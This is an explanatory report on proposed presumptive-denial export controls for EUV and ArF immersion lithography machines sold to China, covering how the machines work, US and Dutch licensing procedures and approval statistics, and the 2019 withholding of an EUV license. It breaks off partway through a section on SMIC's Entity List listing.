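# Presumptive denial of export licenses for EUV and ArF immersion lithography machines to China

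## What EUV and ArF immersion machines do, and who makes them

Under a presumption of denial, a licensing agency refuses an export application unless the applicant shows why the sale should go ahead. In 2021 a US government commission proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan apply this rule to exports to China of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) and argon fluoride (ArF) immersion lithography machines, which print the circuits of advanced computer chips. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. Immersion machines are still sold there under partial controls, but a bill before the US Congress in December 2026 would apply a presumption of denial to all immersion machines bound for anywhere in China.

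Whether that would work depends a good deal on what the machines can do. Immersion is an older technology than EUV, and its machines are cheaper and print coarser features, but a chipmaker willing to take more time can use them to get close to the same result.

### Printing a chip, one layer at a time

A chip is a stack of patterned layers built on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. *Lithography principles*, a primer from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the business, describes a lithography machine as "essentially a projection system". The machine shines light through a mask, or reticle, which is a blueprint of one layer. Its optics shrink the image, usually to a quarter of its size, and focus it on the wafer, which has a light-sensitive coating. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy, repeating until the wafer is full.

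Exposure is one of about seven steps in the chipmaking cycle described in ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. The fab (the factory that makes the chips) deposits a film of material on the wafer, coats it with light-sensitive resist, exposes the resist, then bakes and develops it so that the pattern sets. Next it etches away the film where the resist doesn't cover it. It may also bombard the wafer with ions to change how the silicon conducts electricity. Last, it strips the leftover resist and starts on the next layer. Finishing a wafer takes hundreds of steps and up to six months.

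Lithography limits both the fineness of a fab's features and the number of wafers it can process. Deposition and etching tools work on the whole wafer at once and mostly follow the pattern left by the exposure, so fineness depends largely on the lithography machine. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calculates that an immersion machine running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour makes about 2.4 million passes a year. Every layer of every wafer needs at least one pass. If a layer needs four, the machine can finish that layer on only 600,000 wafers a year. A fab that is short of machines can therefore make finer features by using more passes per layer, but it will finish far fewer wafers.

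### How fine a single exposure can be

Light spreads as it passes through small openings, so every machine has a smallest pattern it can print. The usual yardstick is the half-pitch. Pitch is the distance from one line to the next in a row of evenly spaced lines; half of it is the width of one line, if lines and gaps are equal. The formula, the Rayleigh criterion, is short:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

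Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 combines everything else, such as the angle of the illumination, the chemistry of the resist and corrections to the mask. ASML's *The Rayleigh criterion* puts the physical minimum for k1 at 0.25. Diffraction sets this limit. A row of fine lines splits the light into separate beams, and the finer the lines, the wider the angle between the beams. The lens has to catch at least two neighboring beams to form an image of the lines. At k1 = 0.25, the two beams just fit at opposite edges of the lens. If the lines are any finer, one beam misses the lens and the image is a uniform gray with no pattern.

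Production runs somewhat above the floor. With k1 at 0.27 for the two ArF machines and 0.32 for EUV, which are about the values that the machines' rated resolutions imply, the formula gives:

| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Half-pitch in practice | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry ArF | 193 nm | 0.93 | 56 nm | 52 nm |
| ArF immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 39 nm | 36 nm |
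| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 13 nm | 10 nm |

The first two machines use the same laser light, but the immersion machine has a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Numerical aperture equals the refractive index of the material in that gap multiplied by the sine of the steepest angle at which light arrives. Air has an index of 1 and no sine exceeds 1, so a dry machine's numerical aperture cannot exceed 1. Water has an index of about 1.44 at this wavelength. Multiplying the dry machine's aperture of 0.93 by 1.44 gives 1.34, so nearly all of the gain comes from the water. ASML developed the technique in 2003, according to its *Lenses & mirrors*.

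EUV light has a wavelength fourteen times shorter than ArF light, but EUV optics have an aperture only a quarter as large, so the net gain in half-pitch is about threefold. To make the light, one laser pulse flattens a droplet of tin and a second vaporizes it into a plasma; ASML's *Light & lasers* gives the rate as 50,000 times a second. Glass and air both absorb EUV, so the machine directs the beam with mirrors in a vacuum. Each mirror loses about 30% of the light that hits it. The light reflects eleven times, counting the mask, which is itself a mirror, so about 2% (0.7 to the eleventh power) reaches the wafer.

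The American Enterprise Institute's report prices these machines at $150 million to $400 million each, but it also values about 90 immersion machines at $5 billion to $7 billion, or roughly $55 million to $80 million each. The most expensive EUV machines have a numerical aperture of 0.55, which reduces the half-pitch to about 8 nm. ASML expects them to start supporting high-volume production in 2027.

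### Multipatterning, and why alignment becomes the hard part

The formula limits a single exposure. It says nothing about how many exposures a fab may use on one layer, and multipatterning exploits this.

A fab can use an immersion machine to make lines too closely spaced to print in one exposure. For a layer with one line every 40 nm (a half-pitch of 20 nm), for example, the fab can split the design across two masks, each carrying every other line. The lines on each mask are then 80 nm apart, which the machine can just print. The fab exposes the first mask and etches the pattern into a hard film on the wafer. It then applies fresh resist, exposes the second mask with its lines falling in the gaps left by the first, and etches the film again. The film now holds both sets of lines, and a final etch transfers the combined pattern into the material underneath. Using three or four masks allows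 even closer spacing.

The weakness of multipatterning is that the second set of lines has to land exactly between the lines of the first. If it lands 3 nm to one side, gaps that should all be 20 nm alternate between 17 and 23 nm, and the chip's electrical behavior varies with them. Engineers call the accuracy of this placement overlay. Overlay matters in any chip because each layer has to connect to the one below. In multipatterning, overlay errors also distort the pattern within a layer, whereas a single exposure places all the lines at once.

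Self-aligned patterning avoids part of this problem. The fab prints lines 80 nm apart, as before, but these lines are temporary. It coats them with an even film and etches the film back until it remains only on the two side walls of each line. It then removes the original lines, and the remaining film forms twice as many lines, 40 nm apart. Their spacing depends on the thickness of the film instead of on a second exposure. Repeating the process with these new lines, called quadrupling, produces lines 20 nm apart, a half-pitch of 10 nm. In theory, that is finer than a standard EUV machine can print in one exposure.

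The method yields only long parallel lines that join in loops at the ends. A circuit needs lines that stop and start, so the fab has to cut them with further exposures. Overlay matters again because each cut has to hit its own line and miss the neighbors. Each added exposure also requires another mask and more machine time, and creates more chances of a defect. ASML reports that moving a layer from multipatterning to a single EUV exposure saves masks and process steps and improves yield, the share of chips that work. ASML has an interest in selling the more expensive machine, but the report from the American Enterprise Institute, which has no such interest, describes the same penalties in cost and yield.

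AnandTech's *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV* (2018) reports the overlay figures ASML was working with. A 7 nm process needed overlay of 3.5 nm on the product, which left the lithography machine a budget of 2.5 nm. A 5 nm process needed 2.4 nm on the product. ASML's NXT:1980D, an immersion machine that was no longer the newest, could already meet the 7 nm requirement.

### Old chips and new chips from the same machine

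Names like "7 nm" label a generation of chipmaking, called a node, and no longer measure anything in particular. Until the 1990s the number roughly matched a real length on the chip. Chipmakers kept multiplying it by about 0.7 with each generation, because shrinking both dimensions by that much halves the area of a circuit, even after the real dimensions stopped shrinking at that rate. The tightest wires on a typical 7 nm chip repeat about every 40 nm (a half-pitch of 20 nm), compared with about every 90 nm on a 28 nm chip (a half-pitch of 45 nm).

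By the limits in the table, a half-pitch of 45 nm is too fine for a dry machine (56 nm) but well within the range of an immersion machine (39 nm), so a 28 nm fab would use immersion machines, which can print the layer in one exposure. A half-pitch of 20 nm takes two immersion exposures. EUV makes this easier but isn't essential; AnandTech mentions that GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, designed the first version of its 7 nm process without it. The route that Chinese chipmakers later took was therefore already known.

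The industry calls the finer nodes advanced and the older ones mature, or legacy, but definitions differ. ASML's annual report counts logic chips at 7 nm and below as advanced, while US export rules start the category at 16 or 14 nm. A 28 nm chip is mature by either definition. Mature chips are cheap, and cars, appliances and industrial equipment need them, as the shortages during the COVID pandemic showed.

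Advanced fabs need immersion machines even if they have EUV machines, because they use EUV only for the most intricate layers. ASML's deep ultraviolet machines, which include both immersion and dry models, print most of the layers in the world's chips. Immersion machines also print critical layers in DRAM, the working memory that AI processors use in large quantities.

This overlap is the root of the policy dispute. In *Export Control Loopholes*, testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Dean Ball (2025) pointed out that the same immersion machines can make both 28 nm chips and 7 nm chips that fall under US controls. An official who approves an order from a 28 nm fab might therefore be supplying an advanced production line, while refusing it would deprive a maker of basic chips, such as those used in washing machines. Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White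 House and wants tighter controls, said that Chinese buyers do stockpile such machines or divert them to advanced production, but he did not say how many. He also asked whether helping China expand even its mature production is a good idea. For anyone who thinks it is not, the licensing decision is much easier.

### One supplier for EUV, and nearly one for immersion

ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. According to ASML's *Financial performance*, its 2025 sales included 48 EUV machines and 279 deep ultraviolet machines of all types. The deep ultraviolet total was down from 374 in 2024. According to the American Enterprise Institute's report, 129 of those 374 were immersion machines.

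ASML has one established competitor in immersion machines, the Japanese company Nikon. Canon, the other Japanese lithography maker, sells only dry machines, and Chinese companies are trying to build their own. Nikon sells far fewer immersion machines than ASML. Nikon (2026) reported selling 4 in the year to March 2023, 11 the next year, 3 the year after that and none in the year to March 2026, and forecast 3 for the year to March 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's report puts ASML's share of immersion shipments at 90%. That looks low for recent years, since ASML's 129 machines against Nikon's 3 would be a share of about 98%, although the two companies' financial years differ slightly.

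Nikon is trying to win back immersion lithography business. Its *Q&A of Financial Results for the Year Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) describes increasingly specific inquiries from several major chipmakers about the NSR-S636E, its immersion machine for the most critical layers. Nikon's chief executive, Yasuhiro Ohmura, told the newspaper Nikkei that orders were close and that Nikon could undercut ASML on price. Paul van Gerven (2026), in *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business*, doubted that a lower price would be enough. A chipmaker that adds a Nikon machine to a fab full of ASML machines has to align new layers with layers that an ASML machine printed, and the difficulty of this overlay gives ASML an advantage.

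The companies that make these machines are based in the Netherlands and Japan, and the Netherlands matters far more for export policy. Japan matters mainly because a buyer would turn to it if Dutch machines became unavailable. It is uncertain how much Nikon could help such a buyer, since it sold no immersion machines last year. The United States makes neither kind of machine, but it makes important parts for them, including light sources from ASML's Californian subsidiary Cymer.

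### ASML's immersion models

Export rules since 2023 have distinguished between individual ASML models. From oldest to newest, the relevant models are the NXT:1950i, NXT:1970i, NXT:1980i family (including the 1980Di and 1980Fi), NXT:2000i, NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. ASML was spending on a further model, the NXT:2150i, in 2025.

From model to model, ASML's immersion machines improved mainly in overlay and to some extent in speed, while resolution stayed the same. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* lists a resolution of 38 nm, and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* and *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* both list the same numerical aperture of 1.35, the highest that water immersion allows. René Raaijmakers (2021), in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, reported that overlay error fell from 3 nm on the 1950i to 1 nm on the 2050i. The table adds ASML's own figures for the 1980i family, including those ASML (2015) announced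 when it launched the 1980Di.

| Model | Wafers per hour | Overlay |
|---|---|---|
| NXT:1950i | 175 | 3 nm |
| NXT:1980Di | 275 | 1.2 nm (dedicated chuck) |
| NXT:1980Fi | 330 | 2.5 nm (machine-matched) |
| NXT:2000i | 275 | 1.4 nm |
| NXT:2050i | 295 | 1 nm |

The overlay column mixes different measures, which matters when comparing machines with a legal threshold because governments have written rules in tenths of a nanometer. Dedicated chuck overlay gives the most favorable figures, because the same machine prints both layers with the wafer on the same moving table. Machine-matched overlay compares layers from two different machines, which is closer to how a busy fab works. On-product overlay, the measure in the 7 nm and 5 nm requirements above, also includes the distortions that etching and heating add. Even so, the 1.2 nm that ASML announced for the 1980Di is lower than the 1.4 nm that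 Raaijmakers gives for the newer 2000i, probably because ASML had demonstrated the first figure and guaranteed the second as a specification.

The 1980Fi is the fastest machine in the table, even though two of the other models have higher numbers. ASML sells it as the economical choice for "mid-critical" layers, the ones just above the most sensitive transistor layers, at both advanced and mature nodes. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* describes that related model as a tool for "volume production at advanced nodes" that meets the requirements of multiple patterning. Yet according to Ball, the 1980i family is the part of the range that the Dutch government still let some Chinese firms buy for legacy chips.

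## How presumptive denial differs from case-by-case review

Officials can't tell from an order for an immersion machine which chips the buyer will make with it, so a government that wants to stop some sales and allow others needs a way to sort them. It sets a license requirement, which determines whether the seller needs official permission, and a review policy, which determines how officials judge the application. People who talk about a "ban" on selling something to China usually don't distinguish between the two.

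### Needing a license and getting one

The Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules for goods with both civilian and military uses, separate license requirements from licensing policy. In *Part 742*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export licensing, covers the two in separate paragraphs for each reason to control a product.

Review policy affects only exports that need a license, and most trade doesn't need one. In a report critical of BIS, the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee noted that nearly 98% of American exports to China of goods on the US control list went without a license in 2020. A listed product doesn't need a license for every destination, and exceptions allow some exports that would otherwise need one.

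A countrywide control requires a license for exports to every buyer in a country, apart from stated exceptions, while an end-user control requires one only for exports to named companies or factories. The best-known end-user control is the Entity List, on which the Commerce Department names foreign organizations that need a license to receive specified exports. Either kind can have a lenient or a strict review policy. The countrywide presumption of denial now before Congress would require a license for every immersion machine bound for China, and officials would start by assuming they should deny each application.

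### The scale of review policies

American rules use four main review policies. The first three examples in the table concern the same quantum computing items going to different places.

| Wording in the regulations | Where officials start | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "presumption of approval" | Yes, unless something counts against the sale | Quantum computing items for close allies |
| "case-by-case basis" | Neither yes nor no | The same items for most other countries |
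| "presumption of denial" | No, unless the applicant shows why the sale should go ahead | The same items for China |
| "policy of denial" | No | Spacecraft and their parts for China |

Some licensing policies fall between presumptive denial and case-by-case review. For most goods that it controls on national security grounds, the United States applies a "general policy of approval" to exports to China if the buyer and the use are civilian, and a presumption of denial if the goods would make "a material contribution" to Chinese weapons. Officials must first decide which description fits, so this arrangement involves a good deal of case-by-case judgment. If an application fits more than one policy, the strictest applies.

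Even the strictest licensing policy isn't quite a ban. The law firm ArentFox Schiff describes American licensing policy toward Russia as generally one of denial, but officials review some applications case by case, including those that concern flight safety, humanitarian needs or the Russian subsidiaries of American companies.

It is hard to tell from the text alone how much stricter a presumption of denial is than case-by-case review. The House committee staff pointed out that neither the regulations nor the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind them, defines the phrase. They described a sale of controlled technology to a company on the Entity List for its part in repression in Xinjiang. State Department officials had concerns, but Commerce and Defense officials argued that the export was unrelated to the reason for the listing, and the government licensed the sale despite the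 presumption. The staff wanted a definition under which officials would deny such licenses "essentially in every instance", which would make a presumption of denial almost the same as a policy of denial.

### One application, step by step

When an American company applies to sell a chipmaking tool to a fab in China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) registers the application. Under its *Part 750*, BIS then has nine days to approve the application, return it, tell the company that it intends to refuse, or refer the case to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.

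Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the law and the regulation that support them. If a department misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection.

When the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair, a career BIS official, decides within 14 days. A department that disagrees with the decision has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where officials at assistant secretary level vote within 11 days. It then has five days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, a cabinet-level body under the Secretary of Commerce, which also has 11 days to decide. The head of a dissenting department then has five days to take the matter to the President. The regulation sets an overall limit of 90 days for resolving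 an application or referring it to the President.

By the House committee staff's count, less than 1% of the roughly 41,000 applications that BIS processed in fiscal 2021 reached the Operating Committee. In fiscal 2019 the committee received 380 cases and decided 179 of them without agreement among the departments, approving 123, denying 47 and returning nine. In 23 cases the decision went against the majority of departments. The staff saw a conflict of interest because BIS belongs to a department that exists partly to promote exports, and its official can overrule the other departments. They proposed a majority vote. That could change some outcomes under any review policy, though 23 cases a year is a small number compared with 41,000 applications.

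Applications can also take longer than the 90-day limit, because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) checks on the buyer, and while the US government seeks assurances from a foreign one. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives an average processing time of 62 days, but that covers only the applications BIS finished with. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), an industry survey, describes applications that had been pending for one to two years. The council's members want to sell to China and so have an incentive to complain, but an application left pending for two years is in practice a refusal, without the explanation that a formal denial requires.

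If BIS intends to deny an application, it sends the applicant a letter with its reasons and any changes that would make it reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final 45 days after the letter, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal within the Commerce Department. The Under Secretary, who heads BIS, decides the appeal, and that decision is final under the bureau's rules.

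### What the presumption changes

None of these deadlines depends on the review policy. The presumption matters when officials weigh the evidence, and it matters most when they have little evidence to weigh.

Under case-by-case review, a Defense Department official who distrusts a sale has 30 days to explain the objection and find a legal basis for it. A vague suspicion about the buyer may not be enough. Under a presumption of denial, the regulation supplies a basis for refusing, and the seller must remove the suspicion.

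In a hypothetical case, ten mature-chip fabs each order one immersion machine. Officials believe that two of the ten will pass theirs on to an advanced fab, but they don't know which two. Under case-by-case review, officials who find nothing specific against any buyer may well approve all ten orders, and two machines end up at advanced fabs. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse all ten if no buyer can prove its good faith, so eight honest fabs go without. Better information would reduce both kinds of mistake, but without it officials mostly have to choose between them.

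The seller has no official checklist of evidence that would overcome the presumption. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, reviewers of exports connected with advanced chips are to consider "technology level, customers, compliance plans, and contract sanctity". Contract sanctity means giving weight to a contract signed before the control existed. The seller might therefore offer records of what the fab produces and for whom, a plan for inspections, or a contract that predates the control. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) told Congress that the risk of diversion is one of the main factors in any review, so evidence about diversion probably matters most.

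Officials have limited means of testing such evidence. In fiscal 2025, BIS processed about 30,500 license applications and completed 54 pre-license checks on buyers worldwide. It also completed 1,786 checks after delivery, but for a lithography machine these may come too late, because the fab already has the machine and refusing the next license would not recover it.

A presumption of denial also discourages companies from applying. An application costs money and takes months, so a company that expects a refusal usually doesn't file one, according to *BIS Best Data Practices Part 1*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The effect can be immediate. When BIS put the Chinese memory chip maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List in 2018 with a presumption of denial, staff from the American toolmaker Applied Materials left Fujian Jinhua's new plant the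 same day, according to *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020). Engineers from other suppliers, including ASML, soon followed, and Fujian Jinhua halted operations the next year. The listing imposed the license requirement and the presumption together, so their effects can't be separated, but the suppliers evidently saw little point in waiting for individual license decisions.

BIS tended to refuse many exports of space launch equipment, even to some close allies, until it adopted case-by-case review. In Export Compliance Daily's *US has removed big barrier to space launch vehicle exports, official says* (2025), a BIS official encouraged companies to resubmit rejected applications and expected many to pass easily now, but added that this was "not an automatic approval".

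### The same machine and three buyers

The table shows the likely result under three sets of rules for three hypothetical fabs in China that want to buy the same model of immersion machine, which can print 28 nm chips with single exposures and 7 nm chips with multipatterning. One is a Chinese company's advanced fab, one is a Chinese company's fab for mature chips, and one belongs to a Korean company. The results assume that no separate restriction applies to the buyer.

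| Rule | Chinese advanced fab | Chinese mature-chip fab | Korean-owned fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| No license requirement | Sale goes ahead | Sale goes ahead | Sale goes ahead |
| License requirement, case-by-case review | Probable refusal, if officials know what the fab makes | Probable approval, perhaps with conditions | Probable approval, perhaps with limits on expansion |
| License requirement, presumption of denial, exception for foreign-owned fabs | Refusal; the seller may not bother to apply | Probable refusal, unless the seller can show that diversion is very unlikely | Probable approval under the exception |

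A license requirement, even with case-by-case review, is enough to stop the sale to the advanced fab. A presumption of denial mainly changes the result for the mature-chip fab. For immersion machines, the presumption would therefore mainly stop sales to Chinese fabs that claim to make older chips. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of those claims are false and on whether China's mature chip production is itself a problem, which was Ball's question to Congress.

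Companies that run both kinds of fab complicate the first column. Such a company can order the machine for its mature fab, and officials will then judge the order as they would any other for 28 nm production. Some of the machines that a presumption of denial keeps from "mature" fabs would actually have gone to advanced ones. The reliability of the approval in the middle of the table depends on how well officials know where the machine will end up.

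American rules for chipmaking machines already treat three kinds of buyer in China differently. When a machine on the US list needs an American license, officials presume denial if the buyer is a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips or one whose level of technology the exporter doesn't know. They review the application case by case if the exporter knows that the Chinese fab makes only mature chips and no other end-user control applies. They presume approval if the fab's owner has its headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries, including South Korea. A countrywide presumption of denial with an exception for foreign-owned fabs would change the standard for only one of these groups, moving Chinese fabs known to make only mature chips from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial.

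A government can write the exception for foreign-owned fabs into either the license requirement or the policy for reviewing applications. Until the end of 2025, the United States exempted some of these fabs from the license requirement through a program for "validated end-users", factories that can receive certain goods without individual licenses. BIS then removed three facilities in China from the program, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026). BIS reports that Korean- and Taiwanese-owned fabs in China now need licenses and that it controls the fabs' capacity and level of technology. The owners can still expect to get equipment, but BIS can set terms, which it could not easily do while the fabs needed no license.

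### What the approval figures count

Approval rates for exports to China are often cited in this debate, but they vary widely depending on which outcomes are counted. BIS can approve an application, deny it, or return it without action, for example because the applicant failed to supply information. CSET found that from fiscal 2018 to 2022, BIS approved an average of 92% of China applications if returned applications are excluded, and about 73% if they are included. Both figures cover applications for goods, software and technology, including those for Hong Kong.

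BIS approved 69.9% of China applications in fiscal 2022 and denied or returned 30.1%, according to testimony by Alan Estevez, then its head, that Shepardson reported for Reuters. China applications took about 77 days on average, compared with 40 days for all destinations. BIS approved 85% of applications worldwide in fiscal 2023, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026), so Chinese buyers seem to have had a harder time than others, though the approval rates are from different years.

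Many companies on the Entity List face a presumption of denial. According to BIS data reported by Export Compliance Daily (2024), the agency still approved 2,641 of 3,934 applications (67%) involving Chinese companies on the list from 2018 to 2023, and denied, revoked or returned the rest. The approved applications were worth about $335 billion and the others $545 billion, so BIS approved only 38% of the total value.

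Over about five months from November 2020, BIS approved 113 of 169 applications, worth $61 billion, to supply the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, according to JD Supra's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*. These totals show that a company on the Entity List can still buy a great deal, but not how often a seller overcomes the presumption of denial. BIS applied the presumption only to some of the goods Huawei wanted, as it did with SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and the totals mix applications for those goods with applications reviewed under milder policies.

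A presumption of denial seems to leave officials enough room to grant many licenses or very few, so the administration in office probably matters as much as the wording. In its report for fiscal 2025, BIS counts more than 2,100 licenses that the Biden administration granted for companies on the Entity List, most of them for SMIC and Huawei, and only 16 new ones from the second to the fourth quarter of 2025. BIS wrote the report under the Trump administration, accuses the Biden administration of "rubber-stamping", and omits how many companies applied. Still, the average fell from about 44 licenses a month over four years to fewer than two a month over nine months.

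These figures can't establish how the rule would work for immersion machines, because BIS doesn't publish approval rates by review policy or by how sensitive the goods are, and most of the machines ship from the Netherlands under Dutch licenses. The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) requires BIS to report on applications involving listed companies, which should eventually improve the data on U.S. licensing.

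### The case against case-by-case review, and the defense

The House committee staff read the approval rates as proof that BIS was letting nearly everything through. They argued that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which gives the military access to useful civilian technology, makes a Chinese buyer's promises about end use worthless. In their view, case-by-case review examines facts that the buyer can change after delivery. They recommended a policy of denial for all national security goods bound for China, which is stricter than a presumption of denial. They considered the cost acceptable because licensed exports of controlled goods to China came to $1.5 billion in 2021, about 1% of American exports there.

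The complaint is about the policy itself, which officials appear to have followed. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) examined a sample of 76 of the 17,801 China applications that BIS approved between October 2017 and September 2022, and found that none of the sampled approvals violated the regulations.

High approval rates are weaker evidence of leniency than they seem, because companies avoid filing applications they expect to be denied. A very strict agency could approve 90% of the applications it receives if exporters applied only for licenses they expected to get. For the same reason, a presumption of denial could greatly reduce sales without reducing the approval rate.

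Defenders of case-by-case review also argue that much of the trade is harmless and that blocking it achieves little if the buyer can go elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) said that a unilateral American restriction on goods with foreign equivalents may have little strategic value and may weaken American companies. The rules on advanced chips reflect this reasoning by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review if a foreign-made product that needs no license under those rules does the same job. For immersion machines, however, the argument depends on whether the Netherlands and Japan also apply the presumption. If both did, a Chinese fab would have no comparable machine to buy new.

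BIS had evidently grown less confident in its ability to identify dangerous sales through case-by-case review. In the same 2024 document, it called countrywide controls on strategic goods a "more durable and effective approach" than relying only on particular companies and case-by-case reviews. A countrywide license requirement can still be combined with case-by-case review, so BIS was not endorsing a presumption of denial for everything.

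Case-by-case review also gives a government bargaining power. A government that might approve a sale can ask for something in return, such as inspections, a cap on quantities, or a concession in trade talks. A seller or buyer who expects a refusal has less reason to offer anything. A presumption of denial reduces this bargaining power but doesn't eliminate it, because an agency that imposed the presumption by regulation can also lift it.

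### January 2026: from presumption of denial to case-by-case

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain exports of AI chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change covers chips below set limits on computing performance and memory speed, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Exporters must still apply for a license for every sale, but officials no longer start with a presumption against approval.

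To get case-by-case review, the exporter must meet several conditions. It must certify that the sales will not delay orders from American customers or use up manufacturing capacity that they need. The total computing performance of a given product sent to China may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen its customers, including those who would use the chips remotely. If the exporter doesn't provide or promise the certification, its application faces a presumption of denial.

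The presumption of denial also remains for chips shipped to China from a third country and for chips going to Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese firm seeking American chips thus has a better starting position if the chips are for a data center in China than for one abroad.

BIS estimated that the change would bring in 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply under case-by-case review than under a presumption of denial. This supports the view that a presumption stops some sales before any official sees them. The estimate appears in a routine paperwork calculation, where BIS had no obvious reason to argue for either policy.

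The rule took effect the day it was published, without a prior public comment period. An administration can therefore quickly withdraw a presumption of denial that rests only on a regulation. Supporters of a strict policy have reason to want the presumption in a statute, which only Congress can repeal, but those who value bargaining power have reason to resist that.

### How the Netherlands assesses a license

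Dutch licensing has no equivalent of the American scale. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation sets a common list of goods that need a license to leave the EU, but each member state decides on its own exporters' applications. It must consider its international commitments, its foreign and security policy, the intended use of the goods and the risk of diversion. If another member state has already refused an essentially identical sale, the authorities must consult that state first, but they may still approve the sale.

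The Dutch government also assesses each application individually for the immersion machines it has put under national control since 2023, and it has published no presumption of approval or denial. This resembles American case-by-case review, except that the American rules specify a stricter policy for some buyers. A Chinese fab and its supplier cannot tell from the Dutch rules which orders the government is inclined to refuse.

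Each country decides for itself whether to presume denial or review applications case by case. Most lists of controlled goods derive from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of 42 states. The House committee staff complained that its members agree on what to control but set their own licensing policies. One government can therefore approve a sale that another would refuse, even though both follow the common list.

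Whether a country presumes denial or reviews applications case by case can affect whether its exports need an American license. The United States claims authority over some chipmaking machines made abroad, but waives its license requirement for exports from a country with "equivalent" controls. To qualify, the country has to list the item and apply "the same license review policy", so a country that reviews applications case by case would not qualify where the United States presumes denial. The Netherlands and Japan don't currently have to pass this test, because they are on a separate list of exempt countries.

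A government can firmly refuse licenses without publishing a presumption of denial. The Dutch government withholds EUV machines from China while formally judging each application on its merits. Adopting a presumption of denial would be a larger step for immersion machines, because officials would have to start from refusal even when the buyer was a mature-chip fab that raised no known concerns.

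## 2018 to 2021: EUV withheld, a split rule for SMIC, and the commission's proposal

The Dutch government began withholding EUV machines from China in 2019 without announcing a ban. It let one export license expire and did not issue another.

### A license that ran out

The license was for one EUV machine worth about $150 million. ASML needed a license because EUV machines are on the Wassenaar list, and the Dutch government granted one in 2018. ASML has never named the buyer, but press reports identified it as SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Silicon UK's *US 'Pressured' Netherlands To Block China Chip Equipment Sale* dates the order to April 2018.

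The list did not cover immersion machines. It covered machines using light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, which includes EUV, and machines that could print features of 45 nm or less. But it defined feature size by the Rayleigh formula with a k1 of 0.35, which gives 50 nm for an immersion machine (0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35), even though these machines print 38 nm in practice. Khan's October 2020 survey of American controls therefore lists EUV machines as the only lithography scanners that needed a license for China.

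The Trump administration objected to the EUV sale and first looked for a way to block it under American law. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, the United States could require its own license for a foreign-made product if American components made up more than 25% of its value, or more than $37.5 million for a $150 million machine. The Commerce Department audited ASML's EUV machine and found that it fell short of that threshold.

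The United States therefore had to persuade the Dutch government to block the sale. Defense Department officials met their Dutch counterparts at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. In June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the sale. The license expired unused on June 30. On July 18, when Rutte visited the White House, Deputy National Security Advisor Charles Kupperman raised the issue, and Rutte received an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The Dutch government would normally have considered a renewal within eight weeks of the expiry, but it issued no new license in that time.

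Reuters relied mostly on unnamed sources and concluded only that the pressure "appears to have worked". The timing supports this, since the White House meeting fell within the eight weeks, but the Dutch government never gave a reason. Its foreign ministry said licensing was a matter of sovereign discretion and declined to comment on individual cases. ASML said it was waiting for a decision on a new application.

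In March 2021, van Gerven wrote in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*, published in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, that the renewal of ASML's license had been under review since 2019 with no end date, and that most people assumed it was on hold indefinitely. The Dutch government could have issued the license at any time without changing a rule or explaining a reversal. But the arrangement held, and CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, later called it "remarkably successful". ASML still expected its sales to China to rise in 2020 because it could keep shipping older models.

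### The split rule for SMIC

On December 18, 2020, BIS put SMIC and ten related companies on the Entity List. It cited China's policy of military-civil fusion and evidence of dealings between SMIC and military contractors of concern (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, 2020). SMIC already faced some American restrictions on goods for military use, but suppliers now needed a license to send it anything under American export jurisdiction, and no license exceptions applied.

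Under the review policy, BIS would presume denial for "items uniquely required for production of semiconductors at advanced technology nodes", which it defined as "10 nanometers and below, including extreme ultraviolet technology". It would review everything else case by case.

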